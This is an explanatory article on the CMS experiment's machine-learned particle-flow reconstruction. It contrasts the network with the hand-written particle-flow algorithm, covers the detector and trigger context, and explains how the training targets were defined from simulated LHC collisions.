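# Machine-learned particle-flow reconstruction of Large Hadron Collider data in the CMS experiment

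## What was presented in February 2026, and what does it mean to reconstruct a collision?

Machine-learned particle flow (MLPF) is a neural network that turns the signals of a particle detector into a list of the particles that caused them, a task called reconstruction. Physicists developed it for the Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS), one of the large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where the CERN laboratory collides protons. For more than a decade, CMS has done the central step of reconstruction with the particle-flow (PF) algorithm, a long chain of rules that physicists wrote by hand. MLPF does the same job with millions of adjustable numbers, which a computer tuned on simulated collisions until the network's output resembled the simulated particles.

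### The announcement and the people behind it

The CMS Collaboration's preprint *Full event interpretation with machine-learning-based particle-flow reconstruction in the CMS detector* is dated 24 January 2026. CERN reported the result on 18 February, and the *European Physical Journal C* later published the paper (volume 86, article 1025). According to CERN's *Machine learning to reveal more about LHC particle collisions*, CMS has shown for the first time that machine learning can fully reconstruct LHC collisions, and do so more quickly and precisely than traditional methods. The CMS Collaboration made nearly the same claim on its website.

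Further down, both announcements make the more modest claim that MLPF matches the rule-based algorithm and in some cases exceeds it. The paper's abstract also calls the physics performance "comparable", with improvements in jet energy resolution (10–20% in simulation, over a limited range of momentum) and computing time. The speedup is about 5.5-fold, not the "tens of times" in some news reports. CERN's closing remark about teaching detectors to learn "directly from data" is also imprecise, because the same article explains that the algorithm was trained on simulated collisions.

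The CMS Collaboration, which has thousands of members, signs its results collectively, so the paper's author line does not identify who built the network. The announcements name Joosep Pata as lead developer. Pata is a senior researcher at KBFI, the National Institute of Chemical Physics and Biophysics in Tallinn, and KBFI's *Applied Machine Learning* lists him as head of its work on machine-learning methods for scientific data. The CMS announcement, written by Farouk Mokhtar of the University of California San Diego, also names Eric Wulff, who worked on training and optimising the model, and Ka Wa Ho, who worked on benchmarking it. Mokhtar had already described the project at the European Physical Society's conference in Marseille in July 2025, in a contribution published in the proceedings as Mokhtar (2025), *Machine-learning based particle-flow algorithm in CMS*.

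Pata (2025) recounts how the project developed in *Kuidas tehisaru osakestefüüsika mõõtmisi täpsemaks ja efektiivsemaks teeb* ("How artificial intelligence makes particle-physics measurements more precise and efficient"), which accompanied an Estonian science prize for the work. He describes an international team that he founded and led between 2020 and 2024, with members from CERN, the California Institute of Technology, San Diego and elsewhere. The team published a first version in 2021, trained and tested on a purpose-made simulated data set, and began trials inside CMS in parallel. A 2024 paper applied the method to detailed simulations for CLIC, a proposed electron–positron collider. From 2020 to 2022 Pata also coordinated all of the CMS reconstruction software, which the network would have to fit into, while the experiment was preparing for Run 3, the data-taking period that began in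 2022.

### Four particles on their way through the detector

CMS surrounds the collision point with concentric layers. The innermost layer is the tracker, whose silicon sensors register where charged particles pass through. The electromagnetic calorimeter (ECAL) surrounds the tracker, and its dense crystals stop electrons and photons and measure their energy. The hadron calorimeter (HCAL) is the next layer and does the same for hadrons, the particles made of quarks, such as protons, neutrons and pions. A superconducting magnet encloses most of these layers, and its field bends the paths of charged particles. The muon chambers are outside the magnet, between layers of steel.

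A charged pion, one of the most common products of a collision, leaves a row of hits in the tracker, and the software fits a curved path, called a track, through them. The path bends less the higher the pion's momentum, so the curvature gives the momentum, and the direction of the bend gives the sign of the charge. The pion then crosses the ECAL, sometimes losing part of its energy there, and usually ends in the HCAL, where it strikes atomic nuclei and sets off a cascade of secondary particles. The cascade deposits energy in several neighbouring calorimeter cells, which the software groups into a cluster. Because one pion produces both a track and at least one cluster, the reconstruction has to link them to avoid counting the same energy twice.

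A photon has no electric charge, so it leaves no hits in the tracker. It sets off a cascade of electrons and more photons in the ECAL and stops there. It appears as an ECAL cluster with no track leading to it. An electron makes a similar cluster, but with a track leading to it. Some photons turn into an electron and a positron in the material of the tracker, and these leave tracks.

A neutral hadron, such as a neutron or a long-lived neutral kaon, also leaves no track in the tracker, and it deposits most of its energy in the HCAL. It is hard to measure because without a track it has no precise momentum measurement, and a nearby charged pion may deposit energy in the same cluster. In that case, the neutral hadron appears only as energy beyond what the pion's track can account for. *From particle flow to learned reconstruction at CMS*, an article in CERN's physics newsletter, lists neutral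 hadrons among the most challenging components of PF reconstruction for similar reasons.

Muons, heavy relatives of the electron, are the easiest to recognise. A muon leaves a track, loses only a little energy in the two calorimeters, passes through the magnet and produces a second set of hits in the muon chambers, which few other particles reach. Neutrinos cross all the layers without being detected.

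In a real collision, all of this happens at once and overlaps. In a typical simulated Run 3 event, the reconstruction starts from roughly 5,000 elements. Each element is one track or one cluster, and none is labeled with the particle it came from.

### Events, pileup, jets and missing momentum

The LHC's protons travel in bunches, and an event is everything the detector records from one crossing of two bunches. Each bunch holds so many protons that a crossing produces dozens of collisions. Usually at most one is of interest, and the rest are called pileup. *Overview of the trigger and DAQ systems in CMS* (Trocino, 2025) reports an average of about 63 collisions per crossing at peak beam intensity in 2024 and 2025. Tracks can often be traced to the collision they came from, because the collisions are spread out along the beam line. Neutral particles cause much of the difficulty of pileup because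 they leave no tracks.

Physicists mostly work with transverse momentum (pT), the part of a particle's momentum perpendicular to the beam. For a particle with momentum p that leaves at an angle θ to the beam, pT = p sin θ. They prefer it because they know its starting value. A proton is a bundle of quarks and gluons, and a violent collision involves one of these constituents from each proton. Nobody knows what share of the proton's forward momentum each constituent was carrying, but both had almost no transverse momentum before the collision. Momentum is given here in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for momentum. A proton at rest has an energy of about 0.94 GeV, and the Run 3 collisions had 13,600 GeV.

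Two more numbers give a particle's direction. The azimuth φ is the angle around the beam. The pseudorapidity η replaces θ, the angle to the beam, and is defined as η = −ln tan(θ/2). It is zero for a particle leaving at right angles to the beam and grows as the path approaches the beam line. The tracker and the calorimeters cover the same directions up to about η = 2.5, which is about 9 degrees from the beam, and combining them helps most in this range.

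A jet is a narrow spray of particles that comes from a single quark or gluon. The quark or gluon turns into hadrons within a tiny fraction of a second, before it can reach the detector. Many of these hadrons decay again, so the detector receives a mixture of charged hadrons, photons and neutral hadrons, with a few electrons and muons. An algorithm groups reconstructed particles that lie close together and adds up their momenta to estimate the original quark or gluon. An error in any one particle therefore affects the estimate. Jet energy resolution is the relative spread of that estimate around the true value, so a smaller number is better.

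Missing transverse momentum depends on every particle in the event. Since the transverse momenta added up to nearly zero before the collision, they must do so afterwards. The software adds the transverse momenta of all reconstructed particles as vectors and reverses the sign of the total. If a neutrino escapes with a pT of 50 GeV, the visible particles have a total pT of 50 GeV in the opposite direction, and the reversed sum gives the neutrino's direction. A badly measured jet also produces an imbalance, even without a neutrino, so this quantity is a demanding test of any reconstruction method.

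### From the collision to the analysis

The LHC can produce up to 40 million bunch crossings per second, one every 25 nanoseconds. Some slots in the beam stay empty, so the actual rate in Run 3 is about 30 million, according to Trocino. The CMS Collaboration's public explainer on data selection gives a figure of a billion proton–proton interactions per second, but multiplying the crossing rate by the 2025 pileup gives closer to two billion. Reading out all the data would produce about 30 terabytes per second, so CMS uses a two-level system of filters, called the trigger, to discard most events within moments.

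The Level-1 trigger is built from custom electronics and has less than four microseconds for each decision. It receives only coarse information from the calorimeters and the muon system, and passes on about 110,000 events a second, or roughly one in 300. The High-Level Trigger is software running on about 220 computers close to the experiment. It has access to the full detector, including the tracker, and takes 420 milliseconds on an average event to run a reconstruction that resembles the later, more thorough one but is around a hundred times faster. It saves about 7,000 events a second with their complete data, at about a megabyte each. For another 30,000 or so a second, it saves only a summary of about ten kilobytes containing the objects it reconstructed, and these events never go through the later reconstruction.

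The trigger decides in real time which events to keep, and its decisions are irrevocable, as the CERN Courier put it, so the events it rejects are lost. The complete events that pass go to permanent storage at CERN's main computing centre, where offline reconstruction begins. It is called "offline" because it works on stored data and no longer has to keep pace with the beams. CMS can set aside more than half of the complete events until computers are free, though in Run 3, up to Trocino's talk in July 2025, it had always processed them promptly. Because the raw data remain on disk or tape, CMS can also reconstruct old collisions again with a better algorithm. Run 3 ended on 27 June 2026, according to the CERN Courier, so any use of MLPF on Run 3 data would now mean reprocessing recorded events.

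Offline reconstruction has several steps, which Mokhtar sets out in order in conference slides with the same title as his proceedings paper. Tracking turns hits in the tracker into tracks, and clustering turns calorimeter deposits into clusters. PF then links tracks with clusters and converts the linked groups into particles. After that, other programs suppress the contribution of pileup, group particles into jets and compute the missing transverse momentum. Physicists use the results to search for new particles or measure known ones.

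MLPF replaces the PF step in this sequence. It takes tracks and clusters from existing programs and passes its list of particles to the existing programs that follow, so any track missed during tracking is also missing from MLPF's input. In the announcements, "fully" reconstructing a collision means that the network processes all the elements of an event in a single pass. The timing comparison covers only the PF step, which, according to CERN's newsletter, accounts for only part of the total reconstruction time under Run 3 conditions.

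MLPF also plays no part in selecting which collisions CMS keeps. Other machine-learning systems do, and they are easy to confuse with MLPF. Trocino describes two that run in the Level-1 trigger and look for unusual events. AXOL1TL uses the missing transverse momentum and the momenta and directions of the muons, electrons, photons and jets that the trigger has roughly identified, while CICADA treats the pattern of calorimeter energy as an image. Both are based on networks trained to compress and restore ordinary collisions, and an event that the network restores badly counts as unusual and worth keeping. These systems must produce a result within microseconds, whereas MLPF can take milliseconds because it processes events that have already been saved.

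### Why the type of processor matters

The CMS measurement compares PF on ordinary processors with MLPF on a graphics processor, and the two kinds of chip suit different work. A central processing unit (CPU) has a modest number of powerful cores, each good at long sequences of steps where each step depends on the result of the last. For example, a program might check whether a track points to a cluster, compare their energies if it does, and try something else if the energies disagree. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. It loses much of its advantage when the units have to wait for one another or follow different branches of a program, and copying data to and from the GPU also takes time.

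Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplication, which is close to ideal work for a GPU. Multiplying a table of 5,000 rows and 256 columns by another of 256 rows and 256 columns takes about 330 million individual multiplications. The result has 1.28 million entries, and none depends on any other, so the GPU can calculate many of them at once. A CPU can do the same calculation, but more slowly.

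Conventional algorithms can also benefit from GPUs if they are rewritten. The High-Level Trigger already has about 450 GPUs alongside its 30,000 CPU cores. CMS has moved 35% of the trigger's reconstruction onto the GPUs, including parts of the tracking and calorimeter processing, and Trocino reports that this made reconstruction 55% faster. However, there is no complete and efficient GPU version of PF. Pata calls rewriting such rule-based programs laborious, and the obstacle for PF is its method, which builds the list of particles through a series of links and decisions.

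## How does the rule-based particle-flow algorithm work?

Particle flow takes advantage of some parts of the CMS detector being far more precise than others. The CMS Collaboration's *Particle-flow reconstruction and global event description with the CMS detector* (2017), which describes the full algorithm, reports that the tracker measures the transverse momentum of a charged hadron below 20 GeV to about 1%, while the calorimeters measure the energy of a 20 GeV hadron to only about 26%. In an average jet, charged hadrons carry 65% of the energy, photons 25% and neutral hadrons 10%. Using the calorimeters alone would mean measuring all the hadrons imprecisely. Particle flow instead measures charged hadrons mainly with the tracker and photons with the finely divided electromagnetic calorimeter (ECAL), so only the 10% carried by neutral hadrons depends on the imprecise hadron measurement. The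 difficulty is deciding which calorimeter energy the tracks already account for.

ALEPH, an experiment at CERN's earlier electron–positron collider, was the first to use particle flow. Proton collisions produce many more particles, and many physicists feared that this would cancel most of the benefit. Simulations in 2009 and the first LHC collisions showed otherwise, and particle flow was ready for CMS analyses in June 2010.

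### Linking tracks and clusters into blocks

The algorithm first extends each track beyond its last hit in the tracker, following the particle's curved path in the magnetic field. It calculates where the particle would have entered the ECAL and the HCAL, and links the track to a cluster if that point falls within the area of the cluster's cells. It enlarges this area by up to one cell in each direction to allow for gaps between cells and small deflections of the particle. It judges the quality of each link by the distance in η and φ between the calculated point and the centre of the cluster. If a track links to several HCAL clusters, or several tracks link to one ECAL cluster, the algorithm keeps only the link with the shortest distance.

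Closeness is a useful guide because the magnetic field is strong and the ECAL cells are small. A charged particle with a pT of 20 GeV reaches the ECAL about 5 cm from a photon that started in the same direction, and the crystals are 2.2 cm wide, so the two usually leave separate clusters. The HCAL is much coarser and can separate charged from neutral hadrons only in jets with a pT up to 200–300 GeV.

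Other links connect ECAL clusters to the HCAL clusters behind them, and tracks in the tracker to signals in the muon chambers. Electrons need a special kind of link because they often radiate photons as they pass through the tracker material. The photons travel straight while the electron's path keeps bending, so at every tracker layer the program draws a tangent to the electron's path and looks for a cluster where it reaches the ECAL.

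Elements connected directly or through other elements form a block. The CMS Collaboration illustrates this with a simulated 65 GeV jet of five particles: two charged pions, two photons and a neutral kaon. They produce two tracks, four ECAL clusters and two HCAL clusters. Both tracks point close to both HCAL clusters, so these four elements form one block with an ECAL cluster from one of the pions. The three remaining ECAL clusters have no links, so each forms its own block. Most blocks in real events are similarly small, and the rest of the algorithm processes them one at a time.

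### Identifying the particles in order

Within each block, the algorithm looks for the most recognisable particles first and removes their tracks and clusters before looking for the next kind.

The program identifies muons first. It accepts an isolated muon at once. A muon counts as isolated if the other tracks and energy deposits around it add up to no more than 10% of its pT. Muons inside jets must pass stricter tests. Below 200 GeV, a muon's momentum comes from its track in the tracker. Above that, the path is so straight that the muon chambers can improve the measurement, so the program fits the path in several ways and chooses the best fit.

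The algorithm identifies electrons next. It calculates an electron's energy from the momentum of its track and the energy of its ECAL clusters, including those from photons the electron radiated. To tell electrons from hadrons, it feeds up to fourteen measured quantities into boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. The "rule-based" algorithm therefore contains a trained component within a sequence that physicists wrote by hand. At this stage it also identifies isolated photons above 10 GeV and takes their energy from the ECAL.

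Most of what remains comes from hadrons and from photons inside jets. Up to η = 2.5, where the tracker ends, the algorithm labels every remaining ECAL cluster without a track as a photon and every HCAL cluster without a track as a neutral hadron. This rule is wrong for neutral hadrons that deposit energy in the ECAL, including the kaon in the five-particle jet, which the algorithm labels as a photon. The CMS Collaboration accepts the error because photons carry 25% of a jet's energy, while neutral hadrons leave only 3% of it in the ECAL. When a hadron is mislabeled this way, a correction meant for photons leaves its ECAL energy 20–40% too low.

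The hardest cases are the HCAL clusters that do have tracks. Each track becomes a charged hadron, but a neutral particle may have added energy to the same cluster. To find out, the program compares the total momentum of the tracks with the calorimeter energy. It first has to correct the calorimeter energy, because the raw signal can be up to 40% too low for low-energy hadrons:

E(corrected) = a + b × E(ECAL) + c × E(HCAL)

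The constant a, which is 2.5 or 3.5 GeV depending on where the cascade began, compensates for energy in cells whose signals were too weak to be counted. The factors b and c vary with the hadron's energy and direction. Physicists determined all three from simulated neutral kaons, and the algorithm uses the same formula to calculate the energy of neutral hadrons in the HCAL.

### A 20 GeV track and a 32 GeV cluster

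Suppose that a charged pion's track has a momentum of 20 GeV and points at calorimeter deposits with a corrected energy of 32 GeV. At these energies the pion's mass is negligible, so it should deposit about 20 GeV, and the excess is 12 GeV. Whether that means anything depends on how much the calorimeter reading varies from one pion to the next. CMS measured this variation in a test beam of pions:

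σ/E = 110%/√E ⊕ 9%

Here E is the energy in GeV, σ is the typical error, and ⊕ means the square root of the sum of the two terms' squares. For a 20 GeV pion, the first term is 24.6%, which combines with the 9% term to give 26.2%, or 5.2 GeV. The track's uncertainty is only about 0.2 GeV, so it hardly matters.

According to the 2017 description, the program may infer a neutral particle when the excess is larger than the expected calorimeter resolution. An excess of 12 GeV is 2.3 times the expected 5.2 GeV, so the program infers one. The pion keeps the 20 GeV from its track, and the kind of neutral particle depends on where the energy lies:

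- If all 32 GeV is in the HCAL, the program adds a neutral hadron of 12 GeV.
- If 15 GeV is in the ECAL, the excess is smaller than the ECAL energy, so the program attributes all of it to a photon of about 12 GeV.
- If only 5 GeV is in the ECAL, the program adds a photon of about 5 GeV and a neutral hadron of about 7 GeV.

If the calorimeters measured 24 GeV, the excess would be only 4 GeV, and the program would not add a neutral particle. It would average the two measurements of the pion, weighting each by 1/σ². The track would have nearly 700 times the weight of the calorimeter measurement, so the result would stay at 20.0 GeV.

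This test can add false particles or miss real ones. If the calorimeter errors follow a bell curve, about one lone 20 GeV pion in 90 produces a reading of 32 GeV or more by chance, and the program then adds a false 12 GeV particle. Lower-energy false particles are more common, because about 16% of lone pions exceed a limit of one standard deviation. The program can also miss a real neutron. If the pion deposits only 15 GeV and a neutron adds 8 GeV, the total is 23 GeV, and the program discards the 3 GeV excess and misses the neutron.

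Physicists can make one of these errors rarer by allowing more of the other, but they cannot eliminate both. In *PFAlgo.cc*, the CMS source file for this step, the corresponding test for the calorimeters closest to the beam multiplies the uncertainty by an adjustable factor. With a factor of three, the limit in the example would be almost 16 GeV. The program would then rarely report false neutral particles, but it would miss a real 12 GeV neutron.

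Pileup makes the test less reliable. In the 2012 data, each pileup collision added about 1 GeV of transverse momentum per unit of area in η and φ. At that density, the 63 pileup collisions of recent running would put about 4 GeV into a patch of nine HCAL cells. Roughly a third of this comes from neutral particles, which leave no tracks. If the measured energy of a lone pion is already 4 GeV too high, another 1.4 GeV takes the excess past 5.2 GeV, and the program adds a neutral particle of 5.4 GeV. A single pileup neutron could also supply the whole 12 GeV. The program would then correctly identify a neutral particle, but nothing in the block would show that it came from a different collision.

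### What the method achieved and why it lasted

A rough calculation shows how much CMS gained from PF. In an average 100 GeV jet, hadrons carry 75 GeV, and the formula above gives an error of about 12 GeV if the calorimeters have to measure all of it. If PF separated the particles perfectly, only the 10 GeV carried by neutral hadrons would depend on that formula, and the error would fall to about 4 GeV. In practice, *Full event interpretation with machine-learning-based particle-flow reconstruction in the CMS detector* gives a typical jet energy resolution of 15–20% at 30 GeV, 10% at 100 GeV and 5% at 1 TeV. Pileup, missed tracks and wrongly divided clusters are among the reasons the resolution is worse than the ideal. The CMS Collaboration wrote in 2017 that the identification of neutral hadrons limited the resolution.

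In simulations without pileup, PF measured the directions of jets about twice as precisely as the calorimeters alone. It also cut the number of ordinary jets mistaken for decays of the tau, a heavy relative of the electron, by a factor of two to three without losing genuine ones. The list of particles also gave physicists a new way to reduce pileup, by tracing each charged hadron to its collision and deleting those from the wrong one. This removed about 85% of the false jets that pileup creates within the tracker's range. CERN says the method was instrumental in the discovery of the Higgs boson.

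In real data from 2012 collisions, the shares of jet energy that PF assigned to each kind of particle agreed with simulation to within 1% for jets below 500 GeV and within 2% for jets above that. Those collisions had about 20 pileup interactions each, a third of the recent number. Physicists had designed the algorithm without accounting for pileup.

PF also lasted because physicists could trace its errors. In the early data, they examined individual events with suspiciously large missing transverse momentum and found causes in the detector, the input software and PF itself. Many involved muons, so they added a final step that rechecks energetic muons after the whole event has been reconstructed. For example, if PF has misidentified a hadron as a muon, it may also have turned the hadron's calorimeter energy into a false neutral particle. The final step relabels the muon as a hadron and deletes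 the neutral particle if this at least halves the missing transverse momentum. Practically all CMS results since 2010 have used PF, so a replacement has to match years of such corrections as well as the basic method.

### Growing combinations and the k-dimensional tree

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of elements. An event with 5,000 elements has about 12.5 million pairs, and one with 10,000 has about four times as many. The work of searching for matching groups of three grows with the cube of the number of elements. CERN calls PF "fundamentally combinatorial" for this reason and warns that linking becomes more complex as pileup increases and detectors become finer.

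To avoid comparing every pair, CMS uses a k-dimensional tree, a way of sorting points in space that has been in use since the 1970s. Here the space has two dimensions, η and φ. The program divides the points into two equal halves by η, then divides each half by φ, then each quarter by η again, until every group is tiny. For 5,000 points this takes about 12 rounds. To find the points near a given position, the program starts with the first dividing line and, at each line, takes the side that contains the position. It looks on the other side only if the search area crosses the line, so it can usually ignore half of the remaining points at each step.

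CMS's *KDTreeLinkerTrackHcal.cc* applies this to tracks and HCAL clusters. The program builds the tree from the individual energy deposits in the clusters, then searches it once for each track. Searching 5,000 points for each of 5,000 positions takes on the order of 60,000 steps instead of millions of comparisons. The number of steps grows as N log N rather than N², so doubling the number of elements slightly more than doubles the work. Physicists believed that a popular method for grouping particles into jets needed N³ steps until Cacciari and Salam, in *Dispelling the N^3 myth for the k_t jet-finder*, reduced this to N ln N, also by treating the problem as a search for nearest neighbours.

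After linking, dividing the elements into blocks limits the computation. The CMS Collaboration reports that computing time grows only in proportion to the number of particles, because most blocks hold a handful of elements however large the event is. This holds only while the blocks stay small, and more pileup puts more particles within reach of each cluster. Even so, poor scaling is a weaker argument against PF than the cubic figure suggests. Machine learning does not automatically avoid poor scaling either. Pata, Duarte and colleagues (2021) noted in *MLPF* that the usual neighbour searches in machine-learning software scale quadratically, and they knew of no k-dimensional tree that worked with common trainable tools.

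### Sharp limits, retuning and a fixed order

The limits in the rules create sudden jumps. With the 20 GeV track from the example, a calorimeter energy of 25.0 GeV gives one particle of 20.0 GeV. At 25.5 GeV, the program adds a neutral particle and the total rises to 25.5 GeV, so a 0.5 GeV change in the calorimeter energy changes the result by 5.5 GeV. The program's list of particles doesn't show that the decision was close. A method that also weighed the surrounding deposits might do better here, though no method can recover information that the detector did not record.

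Many of these limits depend on the hardware. A calorimeter cell can join a cluster only if its energy exceeds a threshold, which was 80 MeV in the central part of the ECAL, 300 MeV at its ends and 800 MeV in the HCAL. CMS set these thresholds at about twice the electronic noise. If new electronics reduce the noise, physicists can lower the threshold, but the clusters then contain more energy, the correction factors no longer fit, and the test for hidden neutral particles gives different results. Pata and colleagues note that every experiment tunes its own version of PF with simulations, because the detector's details matter so much.

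Because the program makes decisions in a fixed order, an early mistake can cause later ones. If it mistakes a hadron for a muon, the hadron's calorimeter energy stays in the block and can be misidentified as a neutral particle. If it misses a muon, it treats the muon as a charged hadron, which should have deposited much more energy. It can then wrongly attribute a nearby neutral particle's energy to that hadron.

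This step-by-step order is also why PF still lacks a complete and efficient GPU version, as *Full event interpretation* explains. The code processes the HCAL clusters in a block one at a time, collecting the tracks linked to each and marking every element it uses so that later steps skip it. The result for one cluster can therefore depend on the result for the one before. Separate blocks could in principle be processed in parallel, but they differ in size and follow different branches of the program. In *Heterogeneous Particle Flow Algorithms for Event Reconstruction in CMS*, Bocci, Das and colleagues moved only the clustering of HCAL deposits, an earlier step, to GPUs.

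*CMS L1T PF PUPPI* (Summers, 2023) outlines a short, rule-based version of PF for the custom electronics of the Level-1 trigger. This version matches tracks to muons, then to ECAL clusters and finally to HCAL clusters, and it produces the same five kinds of particle. The full algorithm is harder to convert because of all the steps physicists have added to this basic sequence, including the search for radiated photons, the second look at possible muons and the final corrections.

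## What is the network trained to produce?

MLPF learns from simulated events, whereas PF follows hand-written rules. For each event, a training program compares the network's output with the target, a list of the particles the network should have produced, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference. A network that reproduced the target perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes in it, so the target limits how accurate MLPF can become.

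### Why the true particles are not the target

To create the simulated events, the event generator PYTHIA simulates each collision and lists the particles it produces. Geant4 then follows these particles through a model of the detector and calculates the signals they leave. CMS judges a reconstruction by comparing it with PYTHIA's stable particles from the collision of interest, which physicists call the truth. These particles make a poor training target, however, because they do not correspond to what the detector records.

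Some true particles, such as neutrinos, leave no signal. Others fly off too close to the beam line or, like many soft photons, have too little energy to register. If the target included a photon that never reached the ECAL, training would penalise the network for missing a particle that left no trace in its input, and the network could reduce the penalty only by guessing.

The detector also records particles that are not part of the truth. When a pion strikes an atomic nucleus in the tracker, the impact can release new hadrons, which may leave their own tracks and clusters. PYTHIA's list ends before this happens, so only Geant4 records them. Pileup adds many more particles, because the tracks and clusters come from dozens of collisions and the truth covers only one.

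The CMS developers therefore define the target as the particles, from any collision in the event, that leave hits in the detector directly or through their decay products. Mokhtar adds that these hits must survive the earlier steps of reconstruction. If the existing programs make neither a track nor a cluster from a particle's hits, the particle is not in the target, and MLPF does not learn to recover it.

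The training target lists a charged hadron as neutral if it has no track. Tracking sometimes fails, for instance because a pion interacts in the inner layers and leaves too few hits, but the pion's energy can still reach the calorimeters and produce a cluster. Nothing in the network's input reliably distinguishes this cluster from a neutron's, so labeling one charged and the other neutral would give the network contradictory examples. As a result, a "neutral hadron" in MLPF's output means a hadron without a track, much as it does in PF. The pion's energy still counts towards its jet, but later programs cannot trace the pion to the collision it came from.

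The developers also had to avoid counting energy twice, which would happen if the list of target particles contained both a hadron and the secondary particles from its cascade in the HCAL. They wanted the mapping from tracks and clusters to target particles to be simple, because the network has to learn it from a limited number of simulated events.

In *Improved particle-flow event reconstruction with scalable neural networks*, Pata, Wulff and colleagues (2023) used a different target. They trained a version of MLPF for the proposed CLIC detector to reconstruct the particles that PYTHIA marks as stable and that match enough energy in the detector hits. They considered this target reasonable but perhaps not optimal for every purpose. They left the search for a better one to future work, and CMS has not settled which target is best either.

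### Checking the target against the truth

Because the target differs from the truth by design, the developers had to check that the difference was not too large. They first removed pileup particles from the target, since the truth contains none. To do this, they used a label from Geant4's records, which is 0 for a particle from the collision of interest and 1 for a particle from pileup. When a target particle combines energy from both, the label is the fraction of its energy that came from pileup. A particle with 9 GeV from the collision of interest and 3 GeV from pileup would have a label of 0.25.

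The developers then compared the transverse momenta of the particles in the two lists, as well as the jets and missing transverse momentum calculated from each list. The lists generally agreed well in all three kinds of simulated event used for training. They differed mainly at low transverse momentum, where the target lacks the soft photons that leave no usable signal. A network that learned the target perfectly would therefore reconstruct nearly the right jets. Since both lists come from the same simulation, the check cannot reveal errors in the simulation.

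In the version that Mokhtar presented in July 2025, the network also learned to predict the pileup label, and CMS used the prediction to remove neutral pileup particles. For the 2026 version, the developers used the label only in this check and left pileup removal to PUPPI, an existing program that estimates how likely each particle is to come from the collision of interest. MLPF now has the narrower task of reconstructing every particle in the event, including those that PUPPI later suppresses. This also makes MLPF easier to compare with PF, because PUPPI processes the output of both.

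### The simulated collisions

The training events come from three processes. The first produces a top quark and its antiparticle, which decay into jets and sometimes into electrons, muons or taus with neutrinos. The second produces multijet events, which contain only ordinary jets and have momentum transfers of 15 to 3,000 GeV in the original collision. The third produces a Z boson that decays into two taus, both of which decay into hadrons and leave narrow jets with few particles.

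| Use | Collision energy | Pileup collisions | Top quark pairs | Multijet | Z to two taus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 14 TeV | 55–75 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Training and validation | 14 TeV | none | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Testing | 13.6 TeV | 55–75 | 100,000 | 500,000 | – |
| Testing | 13.6 TeV | none | 200,000 | 200,000 | – |

The developers trained the network on 80% of the events in the first two rows and kept 20% for validation, to check during training that it also worked on events it had not learned from. That leaves 1.2 million training events with pileup. At about 5,000 elements each, they contain roughly six billion tracks and clusters, each of which is a training example. The developers found that larger samples improved the results, particularly by making rare large errors less common, but disk space and computing time limited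 how many events they could use.

According to Mokhtar, the training events simulate the detector and collider as they were in 2023, with the number of pileup collisions spread evenly over the range. The test events use 2024 detector conditions and the actual Run 3 energy of 13.6 TeV. This is a fairly mild test of how the network handles different conditions, because the energy is only 3% lower than in training, the pileup range is the same and both test processes also appear in the training data.

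### Assigning each particle to one element

The number of particles in an event differs from the number of elements and changes from event to event. MLPF therefore produces one output for every element, which may be a particle or nothing. To determine which output to compare with which target particle during training, the developers assign each target particle in advance to a single track or cluster, called its primary element. A charged particle is assigned to its track, and a neutral particle to the cluster that received the largest part of its energy. For every element without an assigned particle, the correct output is nothing.

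In the simulated five-particle jet used earlier to illustrate PF's blocks, the target assigns the two charged pions to their tracks and the two photons to two of the four ECAL clusters. It assigns the neutral kaon to the ECAL cluster the kaon produced, assuming that this cluster holds most of the kaon's recorded energy. The last ECAL cluster and the two HCAL clusters contain energy from the pions, so the network should output nothing for them. PF labels the kaon as a photon, but MLPF's target labels the kaon's cluster as a "neutral hadron", so the network could learn a distinction that PF does not make.

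The same applies to the earlier example of a 20 GeV pion and 32 GeV of calorimeter energy. Suppose that all the energy is in one HCAL cluster and that the simulation contains a 12 GeV neutron there. The correct outputs are a charged hadron of 20 GeV for the track and a neutral hadron of 12 GeV for the cluster, even though the pion supplied 20 of the cluster's 32 GeV. If the simulation instead contains only the pion, and the calorimeter reading is 12 GeV too high, the correct output for the cluster is no particle. The track and the total energy are the same in both cases, so the network can distinguish them, if at all, only by other features, such as the cluster's shape and surroundings.

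When two neutral particles deposit most of their energy in the same cluster, the developers merge them into one target particle with their combined energy and the type of the larger contributor. For example, a 7 GeV photon and a 5 GeV neutron would become a 12 GeV photon. The energy of the jet stays about right, but the neutron is missing from the target. Even a perfectly trained network would not output the two particles separately, because the target contains only one.

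### Methods that let particles share clusters

Primary elements simplify the relation between particles and detector elements. A particle can leave energy in several clusters, and a cluster can contain energy from several particles. The developers acknowledge this, and other physicists have designed methods that represent the relation more accurately.

Kieseler (2020), in *Object condensation*, proposed letting the network choose which input represents each particle. For every input, the network produces a score s between 0 and 1 and a position in an abstract space. The training treats the inputs like electric charges, with the size of the charge depending on the score:

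q = artanh²(s) + q(min)

The constant q(min) gives every input at least a small charge. The first term rises steeply as the score approaches 1: it is 0.01 for a score of 0.1 and about 2.2 for a score of 0.9. Within each true particle, the input with the largest charge attracts the others from the same particle and repels inputs from elsewhere. If d is the distance from that input in the abstract space, the two potentials are:

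V(attractive) = q × d²

V(repulsive) = q × max(0, 1 − d)

The attraction grows with distance, while the repulsion stops at a distance of 1. Training moves the inputs towards the arrangement with the lowest energy, in which each particle's inputs gather around one with a high score. This input, which Kieseler calls the condensation point, carries the predicted type and momentum of the whole particle. Giving every input a score near zero would also lower the energy, so another term penalises any particle without a high-scoring input. That term also penalises high scores for noise.

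After training, a simple program reads out the particles. It takes the input with the highest score and assigns to it every input within a chosen distance. It then repeats this with the next-highest score outside that distance, until only low scores remain. In a test with overlapping circles, triangles and rectangles, the network tended to give the highest scores to points near the edge of a shape, away from similar shapes, instead of at the centre. This suits detector data, where two particles can have the same centre and still be distinguishable.

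Pata and colleagues describe MLPF's primary elements as a simplified form of object condensation. Physicists set a rule for which input represents each particle, so the network no longer needs the abstract space or the potentials. They present this as a trade-off between expressiveness and computing needs. The simplification may lose less than it first appears to, because although object condensation can group several clusters into one particle, its training data still assigns each input to exactly one particle, for example the one that contributed most. Kieseler argues that the grouping does not have to be exact and that the method can cope with overlaps, but the method does not directly learn how to divide a shared cluster.

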